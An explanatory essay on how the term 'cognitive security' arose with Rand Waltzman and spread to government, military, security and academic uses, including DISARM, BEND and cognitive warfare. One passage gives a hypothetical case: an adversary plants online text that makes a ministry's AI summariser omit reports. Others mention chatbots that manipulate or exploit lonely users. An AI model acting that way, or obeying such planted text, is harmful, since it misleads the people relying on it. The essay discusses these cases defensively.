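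The Department of Homeland Security announced a third body, the Disinformation Governance Board, in April 2022. The department described it as an internal working group without operational powers, but critics compared it to Orwell's Ministry of Truth. The department suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it that August. Waltzman had given the senators a similar assurance about his Center, but the board's fate suggests that this assurance would not have satisfied critics.

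A proposal from the University of Maryland has a clearer connection to Waltzman, because it uses his term and the Information Professionals Association, which he co-founded, promoted it. The association's *The Case for a Cognitive Security Proving Ground* describes research scientist Brian Pierce's call for a place where government and private partners could simulate influence campaigns and test defences against them. Pierce wanted it to measure how well the defences worked and to examine the ethical and legal issues, both of which Waltzman's research examples had neglected. However, a defence that works on simulated people may fail on real ones. The association thought the proving ground would solve only part of the problem, and also wanted public education and more direct engagement in the contest over information. It is unclear whether anyone built the proving ground.

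### The censorship objection

By late 2026 the Trump administration had closed or absorbed most of the federal offices that did this work. Congress let the Global Engagement Center's authority expire in December 2024, and in April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had inherited its work. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reports that the government also shut down an FBI task force on foreign influence and the Foreign Malign Influence Center, but ODNI said in a fact sheet that it was "refocusing" that center's functions and moving the core ones to other parts of ODNI.

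One of the two reasons ODNI gave was that other intelligence offices already monitored foreign attempts to influence Americans. They may have, but the Foreign Malign Influence Center existed mainly to coordinate that monitoring. Just Security urged Congress to make the administration say who would now coordinate it.

The other reason was censorship. ODNI accused the previous administration of using the office and its predecessors to justify suppressing free speech and political opposition. Its main example was the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop, which appeared in October 2020, during Trump's own first term. ODNI wrote that a predecessor of the office had coordinated with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the story shortly before Twitter removed it. ODNI did not say that officials had asked for the removal, only that the relationship with the companies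 "may have been used" against Americans. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court could have clarified when such contacts become unlawful, but it ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

Iasiello makes the objection in general terms in *keep social media channels open warts and all*. He argues that government bodies of this kind may start with noble aims but will inevitably overreach, until social media reflects the views of whichever administration is in power. "Inevitably" is too strong for a prediction, but his concern also applies to Waltzman's Center, which would have depended on federal money for five years while issuing warnings about political messages. Waltzman set no limits on which political messages it could warn about.

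Renée DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, denies that her work was censorship. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she recalls that platforms removed networks of fake accounts for breaking their rules, then often gave the data to outside researchers. Her group published more than 70 analyses of such networks and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. She was replying to someone who had welcomed a recent takedown as a sign of a new preference for exposing propaganda, and she pointed out that her group and the platforms had been exposing it all along.

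Her reply is convincing for covert foreign networks, because the companies acted against fake accounts and outsiders could check the evidence. It does not answer the complaint about the laptop story, which an American newspaper published under its own name. A body that dealt only with fake foreign accounts and published its evidence would avoid much of the objection, and Congress designed the Social Media Data and Threat Analysis Center roughly that way. Waltzman's broader plans, especially his talk of domestic pollution, would still be open to that objection.

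The cuts continued through 2026. In July, DiMolfetta (2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*) reported that the acting intelligence chief, Bill Pulte, was carrying out a fifth round of dismissals. In October, DiMolfetta (2026, *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say*) found that states and companies were getting less federal help against foreign influence before the midterm elections, even as AI was making such operations easier.

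Congress may also narrow what is left. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would stop the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on Americans. It would also bar ODNI from using one of its main budget accounts to support analytic work by nonprofits that take money from foreign governments, other than close intelligence allies such as Britain. If the bill becomes law, a centre that followed Waltzman's advice and sought international funding to show its independence from the US government could lose the chance to work with American intelligence agencies on projects funded from that account.

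## How others took up the term and changed its meaning

Waltzman never got the Center he proposed, but military officers, security engineers, philosophers, psychologists and teachers now use his term "cognitive security", often without mentioning him. They disagree about whose minds need protection and from what.

### The Information Professionals Association

The Information Professionals Association, which Waltzman co-founded, has stayed closest to his usage and credits him with the term. *MORE about IPA* gives the association's mission as helping people in the field improve the cognitive security of the United States and its friends and allies. The association therefore wants to protect particular countries, mainly from their adversaries, whereas Waltzman's definition covered any large group online. It also does not limit itself to defence, since its podcast notes list influence alongside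 cognitive security among the activities the association exists to explore.

The association is trying to turn the field into a profession. Its president, Dave Pitts, wants chapters in Washington, London and Tampa. Small Wars Journal's *APEX 2026 Research Competition & Call for Papers* (2026) advertised the association's two-day conference on education and professional practice that September. Pitts wrote that cognitive security professionals now come from many disciplines. That variety helps with recruitment, but a profession usually has an agreed body of knowledge, and people who use the term do not yet share one.

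### Treating disinformation like hacking

Sara-Jayne Terp, a data scientist, and Pablo Breuer, a US Navy officer and cybersecurity specialist, came to the subject from computer security. They wanted to protect online communities from organised influence campaigns, whether foreign or domestic. In a 2019 paper with two colleagues, they proposed describing these campaigns the way security teams describe intrusions. They based their approach on ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' methods that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK separates what an attacker wants to achieve at each stage (a tactic) from the ways of achieving it (techniques). Terp, Breuer and their collaborators wrote an equivalent for influence campaigns. It later merged with a related project and became DISARM. It is unclear whether they took the phrase "cognitive security" from Waltzman.

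DISARM has four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. An analyst could apply them to the Muzaffarnagar video of 2013, which showed a Pakistani lynching with a caption that passed it off as the murder of Hindus by local Muslims. The analyst would record under planning that someone had identified an existing division in society, and under preparation that this person had responded to an active crisis, reused old footage and changed its context with a false caption. Execution would cover posting the video and, if the person wanted a riot, encouraging physical violence. The analyst would leave the assessment phase blank, because nobody has shown that the person measured the results.

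Analysts in different organisations can then compare this case with others and look up responses in DISARM's companion list of countermeasures. The European Union's diplomatic service has used the framework in its reports on foreign manipulation. But the classification depends on an assumption about motive. Someone who sincerely believed the caption could have written the same post, and the planning entry would then describe a plan that never existed. DISARM has the formality Waltzman wanted for his field, but it lacks the measurement he also wanted, because it records what a campaign did and not whether it changed what anyone believed.

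Companies also use "cognitive security" to mean AI that detects threats to computers. This sense is unrelated to Waltzman's, because a program that spots malware protects a computer regardless of what its user believes. Rajtmajer and Susser (2020), in *Automated Influence and the Challenge of Cognitive Security*, call the commercial sense a marketing term and cite a page on IBM's website as an example. *What is Cognitive Security?*, however, describes the two senses as intertwined.

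### Soldiers and students

NATO StratCom COE, a centre in Riga that studies strategic communications for the alliance, used the term in the title of a study, *Responding to Cognitive Security Challenges*. For one part of the study, researchers played an adversary during a military exercise, collecting soldiers' personal data from social media and using it to target them with messages. Facebook's "suggested friends" feature was especially helpful because it let the researchers start with one soldier and map entire units and battalions. Facebook suspended several of their fake accounts and the armed forces reported others, but on several occasions the researchers still got soldiers to do things that would have harmed an operation.

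This is better evidence of influence than a count of followers or replies, because the researchers observed what people did. However, tailoring messages to particular soldiers is closer to social engineering, which Waltzman distinguished from his field, than to manipulating a whole public. The centre does not mention him in its introduction or conclusions.

Universities have applied the term to civilians. The University of South Florida's College of Education hosted a 2026 conference on the subject. Delamarter's *How the USF College of Education is shaping solutions to protect our cognitive security* presents the challenge as how people think, learn and make decisions in a world full of AI. The threat there need not be a foreign state, or even a deliberate attacker. American University Washington College of Law's *Cognitive Security in the Age of AI* describes a project on more familiar dangers,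 including deepfakes, fake personas and malicious chatbots from both states and private groups. The project's staff also warn that current efforts to counter these threats may infringe fundamental rights, and they want to find remedies that preserve civil liberties.

### Individuals or societies

Kathleen Carley, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a neighbouring field called social cybersecurity. In *Social cybersecurity*, Carley (2020) argues that cognitive security studies how messages exploit the normal limits of human thinking, so its experts need psychology. Social cybersecurity studies people within a society and how someone can manipulate both their community and its narrative, so it requires a wider range of social science.

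One of her cases shows why the community matters. In Ukraine, young men who did not know one another were posting provocative pictures of women. Bots began to mention several of the men in the same tweets, so the men discovered each other and formed a group. The bots then occasionally posted information about where to get guns and how to join the fighting. A researcher who looked only at how each man reacted to a message would miss the main step, introducing the men to one another. Carley does not say whether any of them took up arms.

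She sorts such moves into the 16 categories of a scheme called BEND. Eight change who talks to whom, such as "build" (creating a group) and "nuke" (breaking one up). The other eight change what people talk about, such as "excite" and "distort". The scheme does not separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, since an honest vaccination campaign also builds groups and excites people.

Carley's distinction does not fit Waltzman's work. He defined his field by its concern with large groups, and his DARPA programme tracked how ideas spread through networks. By her criteria, most of his research agenda was social cybersecurity. Her description of cognitive security better fits the work of many later users of the term, especially psychologists who study how one person judges a single claim.

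Carley adopts the US National Academies of Sciences' aim of building an infrastructure that lets a society's "essential character" persist. Looking at whole societies brings its own problem, because somebody would have to decide what that character is. A century ago, for example, many people would have said that votes for women threatened it.

### What defenders may do

Rajtmajer and Susser credit Waltzman with introducing the term and quote his three contrasts with social engineering, but they focus more on what a government might do in the name of cognitive security. It could label suspicious material, remove it, or limit its reach. It could also practise what they call defensive manipulation, sending the same audience counter-messages that may be just as sensational as the originals. Labelling can turn into manipulation too, because someone has to choose which additional information people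 see. Checking for falsehoods would not be enough, because in 2016 the Internet Research Agency also sought out and amplified ordinary users' posts that suited its purposes.

Armed forces usually look to just war theory for ethical guidance. It requires that war be a last resort, that it do more good than harm, and that soldiers distinguish combatants from civilians. Rajtmajer and Susser argue that these tests don't work for influence operations. War has to be a last resort because it kills so many people. Influence operations rarely kill anyone directly, so almost any just cause would seem to outweigh the harm, and a theory that forbids most wars would permit nearly all such operations. Civilians are also the usual audience, and they can take part from home. When the defenders' own public is the target, the armed forces may end up trying to influence the people they are supposed to protect.

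Rajtmajer and Susser turn instead to a 2005 essay by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She pointed out that technical computer security was about keeping information available, uncorrupted and confidential, whereas advocates of "cybersecurity" warned of dangers to society's existence. People will accept far more drastic measures against an existential threat, such as the mass tracking of phone calls after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Rajtmajer and Susser doubt that influence campaigns pose a threat of this kind, and they think defensive manipulation would need a very strong justification.

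They are right that Waltzman wrote in existential terms, since his 2015 brief linked the issue to "the survival of our nation". They are less accurate when they describe his whole-of-nation approach as a continual arms race. He predicted the arms race and proposed the approach as a defence. They leave others to establish how severe the harm is, but research on the 2016 campaigns supports their doubts.

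The language of security also invites the complaint that a government is paternalistic when it hides or labels claims so that citizens will believe the right things, because it treats them as unable to judge for themselves. Buzzell (2023) discusses this complaint at length in *The Ethics of Cognitive Security*. One of his examples is a prompt that asks social media users to consider accuracy before they share a story. Such prompts can reduce the sharing of dubious news, but they do not give anyone a reason to doubt a particular story. Buzzell largely rejects the complaint as a general objection to defensive measures, but he wants their purpose described in less security-minded terms.

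Buzzell proposes treating information as an environment that everyone depends on, because people learn most things from others and cannot check them all. Governments would then look for the causes of a society's vulnerability instead of chasing each false story. One reason is that stories can spread before anyone is able to check them. In October 2023, reports of an Israeli attack on a hospital in Gaza spread worldwide within hours. They set off protests and led to the cancellation of a summit while it was still unclear what had happened. By the time evidence began to accumulate, many people did not trust its sources. Buzzell cites Estonia's defences as a leading example of cognitive security in practice. Pupils there learn about propaganda in subjects such as history and statistics, and the country makes programmes for Russian speakers, who might otherwise be cut off from Estonian sources.

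Waltzman had also talked about pollution of the information environment in 2017. Buzzell's version is more careful because he wants to define a healthy environment before judging what pollutes it. No such definition exists yet, and Hwang later suggested a more modest aim, identifying unfair competition between ideas. Buzzell doubts that anyone can do this without first knowing what fair competition looks like. He also acknowledges that treating causes may interfere more than removing posts does. Reorganising a country's media would affect everyone who uses them, including people who never believed a false story.

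### Wider definitions and attempts at measurement

Other researchers have tried to settle the definition by widening it. In *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era*, Grahn and Taipalus define cognitive security as a state and a process in which undesired malign influence cannot alter human cognition. No society could meet that standard, and the definition leaves open who decides which influence is malign.

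*Cognitive Security* (Ask et al., 2025) defines the term as having trusted boundaries that protect "cognitive assets" from all unauthorised influence or access. These assets include a person's mental processes and nervous system, an organisation's decision-making, and AI systems. Protecting them would involve training people to manage their biases, safeguarding AI, guarding brains against biological or technical intrusion, and designing more resilient institutions.

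This breadth is useful when people and machines make decisions together. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to summarise foreign news, and an adversary plants text online that makes the system leave out certain reports. The officials never see a hostile message, but the attack still distorts their decision. A definition limited to human minds could easily exclude this attack. In *CogSLLaM*, Mator, Johnson and colleagues apply cognitive security to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and note how much people now rely on them for summaries, plans and advice.

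The definition is so broad that it covers problems with little in common. A hacked brain implant, a badly designed committee and a false rumour need different experts and different remedies. "Unauthorised" also has a clear meaning when applied to the ministry's software, but not when applied to a voter's opinions.

A similar difficulty arises with AI companions. *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term for people's control over their own beliefs and actions. A commenter described a man who had used ChatGPT for four hours a day and stopped when his anxiety about romance went away. If his anxiety caused the heavy use, better security would not have helped him much.

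Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*, start from Ask and colleagues' definition but want something they can measure in people. They define cognitive security as the degree to which people rely on constructive, true information when making judgments and decisions. "Constructive" excludes true statements chosen to mislead. They propose measuring whether people can tell true claims from false ones, what people do as a result, and what they share.

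Their model begins with Bayesian inference, in which a person combines a prior belief with new evidence to form an updated belief. In one simulation, people rate a statement's truthfulness on a six-point scale and are inclined to accept what they hear. Each time the statement is repeated, the updated belief becomes the next prior, so the statement seems more and more true. The model accounted for 86 percent of the variation in data from an earlier experiment on repetition (R² = 0.86). A second part of the model, which covers the rewards and drawbacks of acting, shows how people may share a claim they think is probably false if they value the social contact enough.

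The model may explain both habits, but the inclination to believe is an assumption that the researchers built in. The definition also ignores whether anyone is trying to influence the person, so someone who makes an honest mistake about a train timetable is less "cognitively secure" by this measure. And researchers can only score people's judgments when they already know the truth, which is often in dispute during a political campaign.

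In *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI*, Yin and Heng describe a task force they direct at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. They do not mention Waltzman. They want to protect mental processes such as perception, reasoning and judgment, which they distinguish from the beliefs a person holds at a given moment. A false report may leave someone with one wrong belief, but an attack on their reasoning could affect how they judge every later report.

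The task force has proposed four measures for attacks and defences: conversion, persistence, dependence and provenance. The first two would presumably measure whether an attack changes someone's mind and for how long. The task force also plans an inventory, modelled on public lists of software flaws, of features in AI products that people could abuse. The inventory is one of the more practical uses of the parallel with cybersecurity, because a company can redesign a chatbot that exploits lonely users.

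### Cognitive warfare

Armed forces increasingly talk about cognitive warfare, which includes attack as well as defence. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* places the term among a confusing number of competing labels. Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026) reports that the US defence act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to define the term and explain how it differs from existing activities such as psychological operations. The article traces this demand to a report in which a Senate committee complained that people were confusing these concepts.

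The article proposes its own definition, "a sustained and adaptive contest over human decision-making". A side succeeds when it makes better decisions than its opponent, even if nobody's beliefs change. The flooding of the Moscow hashtag would fit this definition well. The article also rejects reach and engagement as measures of success. Yet its evidence from Taiwan includes more than 45,000 fake accounts the authorities detected in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before. These figures measure how much an attacker did, not whether Taiwan made worse decisions.

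This definition treats attack and defence as a single contest for "cognitive superiority", the ability to protect one's own decisions while damaging the opponent's. NATO uses the same phrase. In a foreword to The Three Swords (2025), the magazine of its Joint Warfare Centre, the head of Allied Command Transformation warned that without cognitive superiority the alliance's conventional forces could become irrelevant. NATO's *Chief Scientist Report Cognitive Warfare* notes that attackers can target both troops and civilians, and calls for civilian and defence organisations to respond together. Giordano (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, interprets the report as recognising that conflict increasingly depends on how people perceive and decide.

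The Pentagon is combining defence and attack in practice. Yin and Heng report that its Strategic Capabilities Office has started a programme that will use commercial AI to detect adversaries' material, produce text, audio and video, and measure in real time how well its own narratives work. An official expected the capabilities within three to five years. Ask and colleagues also combine the two, describing their field's purpose as "cognitive safety and superiority".

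Waltzman's 2015 draft had already put detection and the writing of narratives in the same research programme, so the military has returned to something close to his original definition. An army can reasonably defend its own soldiers and try to confuse enemy soldiers. Protecting the public is different because civilians at home may read what their own government writes for people abroad.

### Waltzman's later views

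The Information Professionals Association interviewed Waltzman for the first episode of its podcast in September 2020. He compared the threat to a chronic disease, which people can manage but not cure. Managing the threat is a more modest aim than cognitive superiority, and it fits his idea of cognitive vulnerability, because a society's fears and grievances keep coming back.

Waltzman has also written a series of LinkedIn posts called *Disinformation 101*. The Information Professionals Association's *#208 Rand Waltzman on Disinformation 101* (2024) lists some of the titles, which sound like advice to an attacker. They include "Exploit the Need to Believe" and two "tips" on cognitive denial of service. The recommended reading includes C. S. Lewis's *The Screwtape Letters*, in which a senior devil teaches a junior one how to tempt people.

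Waltzman's main new concern is immersive virtual reality. In the Washington Post article *Facebook misinformation is bad enough. The metaverse will be worse*, Waltzman (2022) argued that it is dangerous because people feel that they are communicating directly, without a computer in between, and that a virtual body is their own. A manipulator could therefore use gestures, eye contact and facial expressions as well as words. In his 2025 essay, Waltzman added that future headsets could record users' emotional reactions. Skin sensors can measure how strongly someone feels, muscle sensors can detect fleeting expressions, and eye trackers can show what has caught their attention. An adversary could use these readings to adjust the scene until it had the desired effect.

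As evidence, Waltzman points to therapists who use virtual reality to provoke fear in patients with phobias. Those patients agree to the treatment, and fearing a virtual spider is very different from believing a political rumour. He suggests that fear makes people more receptive to rumours and conspiracy theories, but he does not cite a virtual reality experiment that tests this.

In 2022 Waltzman called for a thorough review of the psychological research and for an "emotional canary", an artificial character that would move around virtual worlds and warn people when it detected manipulation. The canary would have to distinguish manipulation from an emotionally powerful speech, and he does not explain how. By 2025 he had adopted the term "cognitive warfare" and was writing about protecting "our forces" instead of users in general. He wanted a catalogue of manipulation techniques, training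 to help troops resist them, and new command structures. These changes may partly reflect his audience, since he wrote the later essay for the Defense Department's Irregular Warfare Center.

Waltzman does not appear to have published an assessment of generative AI. The notes to his 2022 Information Professionals Association interview, *#100 Rand Waltzman on the Metaverse and Immersive Virtual Reality*, list the language model GPT-3 as a resource, but his 2025 essay does not discuss such systems. This gap is surprising, given his 40 years of work in AI. The manipulation he fears in virtual reality depends on headsets full of sensors, while chatbots have far more users and can adjust their arguments to what a person types.
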